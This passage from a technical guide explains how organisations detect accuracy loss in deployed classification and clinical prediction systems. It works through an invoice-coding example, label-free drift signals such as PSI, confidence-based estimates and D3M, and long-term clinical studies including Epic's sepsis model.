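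Testing many groups separately brings back the problem of repeated testing. If the invoice company tests 20 branches at the 5% level and none has declined, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The company can choose in advance the few groups where errors are costly, such as capital equipment, and give each a sample large enough to test it against its own floor. For the rest, Dolin and colleagues point to procedures that control the share of alarms that are false across many simultaneous monitors. The company should audit a fresh sample from any branch that stands out before acting on the result, because the worst of 20 results is partly due to bad luck, just as chance inflated the best of ten validation scores.

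## Drift signals that need no checked answers, and how they fare in experiments

An audit of 200 invoices a month needs nearly three months to detect a fall in accuracy from 97% to 95%. In that time the system codes 30,000 invoices and records each one. The company can use these records to track proxy signals, which are quantities that may indicate a loss of accuracy and can be observed without checked answers, such as the mix of suppliers or the system's confidence in its codes. Proxy signals cost little and are quick to obtain, but each depends on an assumption about how it relates to accuracy.

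### Two Januaries that no monitor can tell apart

If the finance department changes its rule for cloud software subscriptions in January, the system's old code for them becomes wrong, and its accuracy that month is about 93% instead of the 97% it would have been under the old rule. The 10,000 invoices are the same in either case, and the system gives them the same codes with the same confidence.

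If the invoices and the system's output are the same whether or not accuracy has fallen, a monitor that uses only these has the same chance of raising an alarm in both cases. Its chance of detecting the loss is therefore no higher than its false-alarm rate. More invoices would not help, because they would also be the same in both cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this limit is general. Even someone who knows everything about the old cases, their correct answers and the new inputs can't work out an arbitrary system's accuracy on the new cases without an assumption that settles how likely each answer is for each new input.

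Two reasonable assumptions can also contradict each other. Garg and colleagues show this with two overlapping bell curves, and invoices provide a simpler example. Suppose the company buys only stationery and equipment, in equal numbers. All equipment invoices have two pages, and so do 20% of stationery invoices. A simple system codes every one-page invoice as stationery and every two-page invoice as equipment, and it is right 90% of the time. Then the share of one-page invoices rises from 40% to 60%.

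| Assumption | What must have happened | Accuracy now |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift: invoices of a given length have the same mix of correct codes as before | More one-page invoices arrived, and five in six two-page invoices are still for equipment | 93% |
| Changed case mix: each kind of purchase has the same mix of lengths as before | Stationery rose from 50% to 75% of purchases | 85% |

Both explanations fit the invoices perfectly, but accuracy rose under one and fell under the other, so a method that gives the right answer for one must give the wrong answer for the other. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020), for instance, relies on the second assumption to detect changes without correct answers. The company may be able to choose between the explanations with outside information, such as its purchase orders.

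### Distance between old and new inputs

The simplest proxy signal measures how much this month's invoices differ from the validation invoices. Lenders have long used the *population stability index*, or PSI, to compare new loan applicants with the applicants behind a credit score. It sorts cases into bins and compares the share in each bin:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of validation cases in bin i, and aᵢ is the share of production cases. A bin contributes nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if the share moves in either direction. In the warehouse example, equipment grows from 10% to 30% of invoices and everything else shrinks from 90% to 70%. If the company can recognise equipment invoices by their supplier, the index is

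PSI = 0.20 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.10) − 0.20 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27

A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats values below 0.1 as stable, values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and values above 0.25 as a large one. Three changes at the invoice company illustrate that these cut-offs have no connection to accuracy.

| Change | PSI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment rises from 10% to 30% of invoices | 0.27 | Falls from 97% to 95% |
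| Paper scans fall from 50% to 10% of invoices, and the system reads electronic invoices at least as well | 0.88 | Unchanged or better |
| The coding rule for software subscriptions changes | 0 | Falls from 97% to 93% |

The cut-offs are also the same for every sample size. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B − 1) × (1/N + 1/M), where B is the number of bins and N and M are the sizes of the two samples. With ten bins and 2,000 validation invoices, that average is 0.18 for a branch with 50 invoices, so the branch will usually look unstable even when nothing has changed. For a full month of 10,000 invoices, the average is 0.005. A PSI of 0.05 would be nine times that, yet the rule of thumb would class it as stable. A company that uses the index should calculate its own cut-off from the sample sizes, and even then the result only shows that the inputs changed.

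Formal statistical tests account for sample size, but they can still miss changes. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several such tests on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs in ten classes. They altered the test images by adding noise, rotating and moving them, or removing images from one class, then counted how often each test reported a difference at the 5% significance level. A test on the raw pixels detected 36% of the alterations when given 100 images and 72% when given 10,000.

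With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large alterations but only 14% of small ones. When an alteration affected only a tenth of the images, the detection rate was 25% with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. An invoice company would often face such limited changes, because one supplier's new layout affects only a small part of the month's invoices.

Some of the differences the tests did detect were harmless. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from half of the angles around them, then gave it photographs from the other half. The tests clearly detected the new angles, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests even found a highly significant difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which are supposed to be a random split. People had drawn the sixes at a slightly different slant,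 which did not reduce the classifier's accuracy either.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest following an alarm with a few checked answers. They train a second classifier to distinguish new cases from old ones, and reviewers check the cases it ranks as most typical of the new data. In their experiments, checking between one in a thousand and one in a hundred cases was enough to approximate accuracy well. For a month's 10,000 invoices, that would be 10 to 100. Because these would be the month's most unusual invoices, a high error rate among them would help accountants locate the problem but could overstate its size.

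It also helps to know what was happening around the system. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies on monitoring, gives the example of a shopping site that predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop and trigger a drift alert. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have skewed the traffic temporarily and harmlessly. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a data feed may have broken and needs repair. An engineer can't tell from the alert alone which of these happened, and engineers who receive many such alerts tire of them.

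The invoice company has similar records. The building plan explains the surge in equipment, and the vendor's release notes explain the sudden change in codes. The change to the subscription rule doesn't show in the invoices, so the only early warning is the minutes of the meeting where it was made. Whoever edits the coding manual should therefore have to tell whoever monitors the system.

### Changes in the system's answers

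A monitor can also compare the system's outputs, such as the share of invoices it codes as equipment. This is easier than comparing scanned pages and more closely related to the task. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the best test compared how the classifier spread its confidence across the possible answers. This test performed much better than one that used only the final answers.

| What the test compared | Changes detected from 100 images | From 1,000 | From 10,000 |
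|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's confidence in each class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The classifier's final answers | 22% | 46% | 57% |

If only the case mix has changed, a company can use the system's outputs to estimate the new mix and predict the new accuracy. Suppose the invoice system recognises 88% of equipment purchases and mistakes 1% of other purchases for equipment. When equipment makes up 10% of invoices, the system codes 0.10 × 88% + 0.90 × 1% = 9.7% of all invoices as equipment. If the share coded as equipment rises to 27.1%, the company can calculate that equipment now makes up (27.1 − 1) ÷ (88 − 1) = 30% of invoices. It can then predict an accuracy of 95% without checking any invoices.

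But a faulty update could produce the same 27.1%. If equipment is still 10% of invoices and the system now codes a fifth of all other purchases as equipment, its accuracy is about 80%. That is a loss of 17 points, compared with 2 in the other case.

The company can rule out a faulty update by rerunning its stored validation invoices, which takes less than a day and needs no new checked answers.

### Accuracy estimated from confidence

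Many systems attach a probability to each answer. In its simplest form, *confidence-based performance estimation* averages those probabilities to estimate accuracy. If the invoice system is 99% confident in 9,000 codes and 70% confident in the other 1,000, the estimate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70% = 96.1%. The estimate is correct if the system is calibrated, meaning that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Developers can calibrate a system on validation data, but Garg and colleagues point out that it seldom stays calibrated on unfamiliar data.

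Their own method, *average thresholded confidence*, doesn't take the probabilities at face value. It has two steps.

1. On the validation cases, find the confidence threshold below which the share of cases equals the error rate. The invoice system got 60 of 2,000 wrong, so the threshold is the value that exactly 60 invoices fall below, say 0.72.
2. In production, count the share of cases below the same threshold and take it as the error rate. If 520 of 10,000 invoices fall below 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 94.8%.

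The 60 uncertain invoices can differ from the 60 that the system got wrong, because the method needs only the two counts to keep matching when the data change. The counts will not match after the subscription rule changes, because the system is as confident as before in codes that have become wrong.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on images and text that differed from the training data and compared its estimates with the true accuracy. They also tested plain average confidence and a method that estimates the error rate as the share of cases on which two separately trained models disagree. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after calibration on the original data.

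| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Images of digits from other collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living things, kinds seen in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
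| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence is clearly the best of the three. An average gap of 3 or 4 points is small for some research purposes, but the invoice company wants to notice a 2-point fall. Only the first two rows have an average gap below 2 points, and in the second it is close to 2. The gap is largest for new kinds of living things and objects. These correspond to kinds of purchases the company has never made before, for which it would most want a reliable estimate.

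A simplified model in the same paper helps explain when the method works. Its classifier uses one feature that determines the right answer and another that is only correlated with it, as a supplier's logo might be with a certain code. If the logo becomes less predictive of the code, accuracy falls and the estimate falls with it. But if the feature that determines the answer takes a narrower range of values, the estimate comes out too high. The company can't tell which of these has happened without checking some answers.

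### Disagreement between models

Two models trained on the same data may agree on familiar cases and differ on unfamiliar ones, where the training data didn't determine the answer. Disagreement can therefore indicate where the system is likely to make mistakes. The level of agreement is a poor measure of accuracy if the models share their errors, since two models that learned the old subscription rule will agree on the old code. Prediction-powered monitoring also uses a second model, but it uses a few checked cases to correct for that model's mistakes, which a method without checked answers can't do.

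*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate way to use disagreement, a three-stage method called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It looks for the strongest disagreement between the deployed model and any plausible alternative.

1. *Training.* The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one fixed score. The deployed model uses the average prediction. By drawing from the range, the developers can also generate many alternative sets of answers.
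2. *Calibration.* They draw a batch of held-out cases from the original data and generate 5,000 alternative sets of answers for it. For each set they calculate the share of cases on which it differs from the deployed model, and they keep the largest share. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
3. *Monitoring.* In production, the monitor collects a batch of the same size and calculates its largest disagreement in the same way. It raises an alarm if the result falls in the top 10% of the calibration values, or the top 5% under a stricter setting.

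Suppose the invoice company uses batches of 50, and the largest disagreement was 9 invoices or fewer in 90% of the calibration batches. If the largest disagreement in a production batch is 13, the monitor raises an alarm. The method needs neither the original training data nor any retraining after deployment. But the last layer has to be part of the model from the start, so a company that buys its system from a vendor can't add D3M on its own.

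#### What the guarantee covers

Nguyen and colleagues prove their results for an idealised version of their method that searches all models about as accurate as the deployed one, on tasks with two possible answers. They assume that the inputs may change but the correct answer for each input stays the same, so the proofs do not cover the case of the subscription rule. Under these conditions, the chance of a false alarm on a batch is at most the chosen level, 5% or 10%, plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.

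The guarantee of detection is weaker. The number of cases needed is proportional to 1 ÷ (ξ − 2ε)², where ε is the deployed model's error rate on the original data and ξ is the largest rise in disagreement, from the old data to the new, that any comparably accurate model produces. If the error rate is 3%, 2ε is 6 points, and accuracy can fall by 2 points without disagreement rising that much. The guarantee may therefore not cover the small declines that are hardest to detect by audit.

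D3M also has a known failure case, which is a poorly trained deployed model. Comparable models already disagree with such a model so widely on the original data that disagreement on new data may not exceed the normal level, even though accuracy has fallen. The detection rate then stays close to the false-alarm rate however many cases the monitor collects. Training the deployed model better reduces this risk.

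According to the paper, an alarm means lost accuracy if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is a limit on how far the two input distributions differ, measured by the largest change in the probability of any set of cases. But the cases on which two models disagree are such a set, so their share can rise by at most κ, and the condition can't hold once the inputs have changed. The proofs therefore support the claim that lost accuracy brings more disagreement with some comparable model, while the reverse claim, that more disagreement means lost accuracy, depends on experiments.

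#### Results on harmful and harmless changes

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with seven other detectors on three changes known to reduce accuracy. A heart-disease model moved from patients in Cleveland and Hungary to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. A photograph classifier received new pictures that closely resembled its old test set. A model that finds tumours in tissue slides received slides from another hospital. The table gives the share of 50-case batches on which each detector raised an alarm, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%.

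| Detector | What it compares | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | Disagreement with sampled alternatives | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | Disagreement with specially retrained models | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Deep ensemble | Uncertainty across several models | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Black-box shift detection | The model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Distance from typical cases of each class | 66% | 4% | 89% |
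| Domain classifier | Whether a classifier can separate old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Deep-kernel test | A learned distance between inputs | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| H-divergence | Fitted distributions of the inputs | 37% | 4% | 23% |

The photographs are the most informative column because accuracy fell even though the pictures looked almost the same as before. The five detectors that compare old and new data raised an alarm on at most 12% of batches, about as often as a detector that chose batches at random would have. The domain classifier, which was the best on heart disease, missed the drop in accuracy in 96% of batches. The three methods that use several models detected it in about 70% to 80% of batches.

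D3M needs larger batches to be dependable. On the heart disease task, its detection rate with 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across runs, but with 200 cases it reached at least 99% on all three tasks. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted only runs in which the false-alarm rate on familiar data stayed below 10%, and they chose the settings that best detected the changes they were testing. A company can't tune a monitor this way before deployment because it doesn't yet know what changes the system will face.

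To test a harmless change, the researchers used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained a model on earlier admissions to predict death within 14 days and tracked it in half-year steps from 2018. Its performance barely declined, and D3M raised few alarms at the 5% setting, fewer than the other detectors. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with growing numbers of patients over 85, performance fell clearly and every detector raised an alarm. D3M's advantage on these records was that it avoided unnecessary alarms, but one harmless change in one set of hospitals is weak evidence for other settings.

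Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if harmful drift is rare. Suppose accuracy has fallen in one batch out of 20, and a detector finds 74% of such batches with a 10% false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 batches, 37 alarms are correct and 95 are false, so only 28% of alarms mean lost accuracy. With monthly checks at the same false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 72%.

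### Predicting which cases the system gets wrong

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's continuous alarm to production data without checked answers in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model, an error estimator, to predict how wrong the first model is on each case. The estimator can be useful even if its predictions are poor, because it only has to rank most of the high-error cases above most of the low-error ones.

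The researchers use labelled data to set a threshold so that at most 20% of the estimator's flags are false. For the invoice system, the estimator might flag 3% of the validation invoices: 2.4% that the system miscoded and 0.6% that it coded correctly. If it flags 7% of invoices in production, the company subtracts the 0.6% of false flags and concludes that at least 6.4% are miscoded. The full method then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's bounds and alarm rule to these figures.

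The subtraction is correct only if false flags are no more common in production than they were in validation. Amoukou and colleagues state this as their central assumption and say it need not hold exactly. A new invoice layout would violate the assumption and cause a false alarm if it made the estimator flag more invoices that the system had handled correctly. A new coding rule would cause a missed alarm, because the estimator would flag the same invoices as before and miss all the newly wrong ones.

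In the first large experiment, the researchers removed certain groups from the training data of four tasks (house prices, bicycle rentals, credit risk and health records) and then gradually reintroduced them in production, creating 7,273 changes. They counted a change as harmful if the same kind of test, run on the true errors, raised an alarm, which happened for 2,971 of them. A monitor that reacted to every change would have been wrong 59% of the time.

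| Version of the test | Harmful changes detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the cases above the threshold | 83% | 11% |
| Averages the predicted errors | 67% | 41% |

The second experiment used US census data. For each state, the researchers trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to all the other states over five years. The counting version detected 48% of the harmful changes, while the averaging version detected 1%. The counting version detected changes about 430 cases after they began, on average, and only 2% of its alarms were false.

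These are the most direct figures available on what an alarm means. When the counting test raised an alarm on the census data, the model had almost always become less accurate, but the test missed more than half of the harmful changes. Some of the missed declines were probably tiny, because the researchers counted any increase in error as harmful. The low share of false alarms may be partly due to the set-up, since a model trained in one state will often do worse in another.

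### What an alarm can justify

The sensible response to an alarm from any of these signals is a quick extra audit. Checking about 100 randomly drawn invoices would reveal a collapse in accuracy within days, but detecting a smaller fall, to the accuracy floor, would still take several hundred. If the alarm concerns a particular supplier or type of purchase, the accountants can draw the invoices from that group and get a clearer answer with fewer checks.

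The company should not treat normal signals as a reason to shrink its regular audit. None of the signals change when the rules change, and even when the rules stayed the same, many declines in accuracy in the experiments triggered no alarm.

| Signal | What it detects | Delay | False alarms | What it can justify on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs, including PSI | Changed inputs, harmful or not | Often thousands of cases for a small change | Frequent, because much input drift is harmless | An investigation, if nobody can explain the change |
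| Shift in the system's answers | A changed case mix or a changed system | At 200 cases, about half the changes in Rabanser and colleagues' tests | Harmless changes in case mix also trigger it | An investigation |
| Accuracy estimated from confidence | More cases on which the system is unsure | One batch | Not measured; estimates were off by 1 to 18 points on average | An investigation |
| Disagreement between models, as in D3M | Cases for which the training data left the answer open | 50 to 200 cases | Up to 10% of batches, by design | An investigation with an extra audit |
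| Predicted errors | More cases of the kinds the system used to get wrong | About 430 cases on census data | 2% to 11% of alarms | An investigation with an extra audit |
| Rerun of the stored validation cases | A changed system | Less than a day | Rare, because the correct answers are known | A demotion, if the score is below the floor |

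## Long-term studies of how accuracy changes after deployment

Long-term studies measure how much accuracy changes without interference, either by following systems in ordinary use or by replaying old records as if a system had been in use. In the experiments on drift signals, by contrast, researchers altered the data themselves, so they knew what had changed and when. Many long-term studies come from hospitals, which keep dated records of what a system predicted and what then happened to the patient.

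### Four clinical systems over two years

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. During that time nobody retrained them or changed their input definitions, thresholds or intended use. System A estimates the risk that a ward patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. System B estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days. Together they made about 1.8 million predictions.

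The study measures the discrimination and calibration of these systems. Discrimination is how well a system ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely stated risks match actual frequencies. When they match, the calibration slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks stated too high and low risks too low.

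A system can lose its calibration and still rank patients well. If a new treatment halves every patient's risk, their ranking stays the same, but every predicted risk is now twice the true one.

| System | AUROC in validation | First six months | Later | Calibration slope in validation | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
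| B, sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D, scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In Systems A and B, the AUROC fell by one point in the first six months, which is within the margin of error, while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. System D doesn't fit this pattern well, because its AUROC fell three points in the first six months and seven overall, the largest drop of the four systems, while its calibration slope fell the least. System C's AUROC hardly fell, and its confidence intervals before and after deployment overlap widely.

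System A's calibration intercept also fell, from 0.02 to −0.36. Kopanitsa doesn't specify how the slope and intercept were fitted. If the slope and intercept describe a single line on the log-odds scale, patients with a stated risk of 80% had a true risk of about 65%, and those with a stated risk of 5% had a true risk of about 8%. With the same drift at the invoice company, codes with a stated confidence of 90% would be right only 77% of the time. A company that lets the system post any code above 90% confidence would then accept many more errors than it intended.

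Some of the drop in calibration slope was probably present at launch. Averaged across the four systems, the slope was 0.08 below its validation value over the first three months, 0.11 below over the first six and 0.14 below over the first nine. If the slope fell steadily, it was already about 0.05 below its validation value on the first day and then lost about 0.02 a month. Each average has a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04, so this split is rough, but it suggests that a trial on live cases before launch would have found part of the problem.

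These figures come from a single author and a single organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the figures against other records of the same products. Kopanitsa warns against treating the rates of decline as universal. The study may also overstate the rates, because it left out any system that staff had retrained or adjusted during the period, including any whose decline somebody had noticed and fixed.

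### Missing and late inputs as early warnings

Kopanitsa also ran a separate regression for each system to see what else changed as calibration worsened, relating the calibration slope to changes in the patients and in the supply of data. The coefficients are in standard deviations. A coefficient of −0.42 for missing inputs means that the slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower when missing inputs rose by one standard deviation, with the other indicators held constant. An asterisk marks a coefficient whose 95% interval includes zero.

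| Indicator | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late inputs | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08* | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Share of patients with the outcome | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07* | −0.08* |
| Patient demographics | −0.05* | −0.04* | −0.03* | −0.06* |

The decline was more closely associated with problems in the data supply than with changes in the patients. In a model that pooled the systems, the data-supply indicators explained an extra 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, depending on which system Kopanitsa left out. The patient indicators explained an extra 5% to 7%.

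In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the system ran, and forms that staff had not yet completed. The invoice system could have the same problem if it uses purchase orders to choose a code. If the purchasing department starts entering orders a week after the invoices arrive, the system would code those invoices without them. The company can count the missing orders the same day, without waiting for anyone to check the system's codes.

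It is less clear how much warning such a count would give. Kopanitsa tested whether missing and late inputs in one period were associated with calibration one or two periods later, and found that they were, whichever system was left out of the analysis. But Kopanitsa gives no lead time in weeks, and describes the signals as either preceding the decline or changing alongside it. The study also has no proposed alarm limit or false-alarm rate, so its results can't be compared with those of the laboratory detectors.

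The regressions show only associations. Each system contributes only 18 to 24 monthly observations, and two quantities that both drift steadily will look related even if neither affects the other. The pooled model includes time as a variable, so it removes a shared straight-line trend but not a shared curve. A rise in missing inputs is therefore a good reason to repair the data supply and audit extra cases.

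### How common declines are

The broadest count of declines comes from simulated deployments. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets on the weather in Basel, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on one year of records and tested it on records from a randomly chosen later date, repeating this thousands of times. Their measure of degradation was the relative error:

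relative error = mean squared error at the later date ÷ mean squared error at training time

They found that this ratio worsened as the model aged, which they called degradation, in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. They do not state how large a rise they counted, so the figure can't be read as the share of models with harmful drift. A model that explains 90% of the variation in its target will still explain about 80% after its squared error doubles, which may be good enough for some uses. The models also predicted quantities such as minutes of delay, and no organisation had deployed them.

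The patterns in these results are more useful than the 91% figure. Some models stayed accurate for years. On the weather data, a neural network performed well for a year before its error rose steeply, while a linear model trained on the same records stayed accurate, so good performance in the first year is weak evidence of good performance in the second. Other models' errors rose and fell over the year, even though the flight and hospital data showed no obvious seasons. A company that compares December with June could mistake such a cycle for a decline. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier avoids this.

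A fixed model has the same expected error for as long as the inputs and their relation to the correct answers stay the same. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that model ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. Their results do show that a change too slight to notice in the data can ruin one model's accuracy without harming another's.

Two studies from the pandemic support the finding that a model can still rank patients by risk after its calibration has drifted. One of them, *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, used records of 34,912 patients in hospital with COVID-19 between March 2020 and May 2022. Calibration drifted immediately, while discrimination, which measures ranking, fluctuated only slightly. New variants and treatments probably made conditions less stable than they usually are in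 hospitals.

*Development and Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Derived Prediction Model* reports that the model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks cases by risk, was fairly steady in simulated use. At a fixed risk threshold, however, the share of serious cases it caught ranged from below 30% to above 50%. Until mid-2021, 15% to 22% of the infections it flagged led to hospitalisation or death, but in the last six months fewer than 7% did. If a system acts alone whenever a score passes a threshold, the organisation therefore has to check the accuracy of decisions at that threshold, even if the AUROC is stable.

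Some deployed systems show no visible decline in accuracy after launch. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray*, followed a model that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays at 12 US hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.70 both in the first week and over weeks 8 to 19. When the researchers split those later weeks into four periods, it varied between 0.66 and 0.74 with no downward trend. But even the first week's AUROC was 0.10 below the 0.80 the model had scored in validation on the same hospital group's X-rays from four months before launch.

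The two identical scores do not establish that accuracy was stable, because their confidence intervals are wide enough that the true AUROC could have fallen by about six points between the first week and the later period. Nineteen weeks is also too short to rule out a later decline. Kopanitsa's System A lost only one point in its first six months and declined more later, and a study of this length and precision would not have detected that decline.

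Researchers may also publish declines more readily than stable results, which are less interesting, while vendors and hospitals have an incentive to keep failures quiet. Some of the evidence is less exposed to these biases, because Vela and colleagues counted all 128 of their combinations, and Sun and colleagues planned their analysis of drift before they knew the result. But none of these studies started from a complete list of deployed systems, so the share that decline is unknown, and a company can't use the 91% as the probability that its own system will get worse.

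### The Epic sepsis model, a gap more than a decline

A system can be much less accurate in use than its developer reported, even if its accuracy hasn't declined since deployment. Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the same model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

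Much of the gap arose because Epic and the evaluators measured accuracy differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The evaluators used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Their study covers a single period of less than a year and reports no trend, so it can't show a decline. A later evaluation at the same university found an AUROC of 0.62, which is consistent with a lasting gap.

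That later figure appears in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), which combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools.

| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
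| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool's accuracy barely changed after deployment, so a decline is not inevitable. Accuracy also varied by location, and in one study the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model was less accurate in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital whose patients change in those ways should check whether the model's accuracy has declined.

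Epic has since released a second version, which it adjusts to each hospital's past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. The new version roughly matched or exceeded Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital can't simply copy another's setting.

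The same study shows how a change in counting can look like a large drop in accuracy. At one health system, the AUROC was 0.90 when the researchers counted one result per hospital visit, but 0.76 when they counted every prediction the model made, at 15-minute intervals throughout the stay. A monitoring team that switched from the first method to the second would report a fall of 0.14 even though the system had not changed.

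### When outcomes mislead

All these studies judge predictions by recorded outcomes, which often arrive late. At Kopanitsa's organisation, the delay was one to three days for System A, three days to two weeks for System B and two to eight weeks for System C. At its average rate, System C makes between 7,000 and 10,000 further predictions in the eight weeks it can take to confirm one diagnosis. The outcomes that arrive first may also be unrepresentative, because doctors can confirm an obvious diagnosis sooner than a difficult one. A hospital that calculates last month's accuracy from confirmed cases alone may therefore overestimate it. It should wait until nearly all the month's outcomes have been recorded, or compare months after the same waiting time.

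Changes in how staff document diagnoses can distort measured accuracy even when no outcomes are still pending. Suppose a system raises 100 sepsis alerts, each for a different patient, and 40 of the patients have sepsis. If staff record all 40 cases, the measured share of correct alerts is 40%. If a new form leads staff to record only 30, the share drops to 30%, although neither the patients nor the system has changed.

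A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless they get extra treatment, and the system issues warnings for 100 patients, including 60 of those 80. If staff ignore the warnings, 60 warnings are correct, 40 are false alarms, 20 deteriorating patients are missed and 880 patients correctly get no warning, for an accuracy of 94%. But if staff treat every patient with a warning and prevent 40 of the 60 deteriorations, those 40 correct warnings look like false alarms in the records.

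| What staff do | Warnings that look correct | Deteriorating patients who had a warning | Recorded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the warnings | 60% | 75% | 94% |
| Treat, and prevent 40 deteriorations | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Treat, and prevent all 60 | 0% | 0% | 88% |

With an accuracy floor of 92%, the hospital would demote the system because its warnings had saved patients. It could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If tired staff later act on fewer warnings and prevent 10 deteriorations instead of 40, recorded accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, above the floor, even though 30 more patients get worse.

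Warnings can also raise their own measured accuracy. In the study of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing. A warning may prompt a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics. If that happened to 10 of the 40 patients with false alarms in the example, and their organs were failing for another reason, the share of correct warnings would rise from 60% to 70%.

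This effect could explain some of the calibration drift in Kopanitsa's systems. Successful treatment lowers the observed risk most among patients with high scores, which reduces the calibration slope, as happened in Systems A and B. Kopanitsa discusses the problem but does not model it. The outcome rate for System A stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so a large effect is unlikely unless the hospital was also admitting sicker patients.

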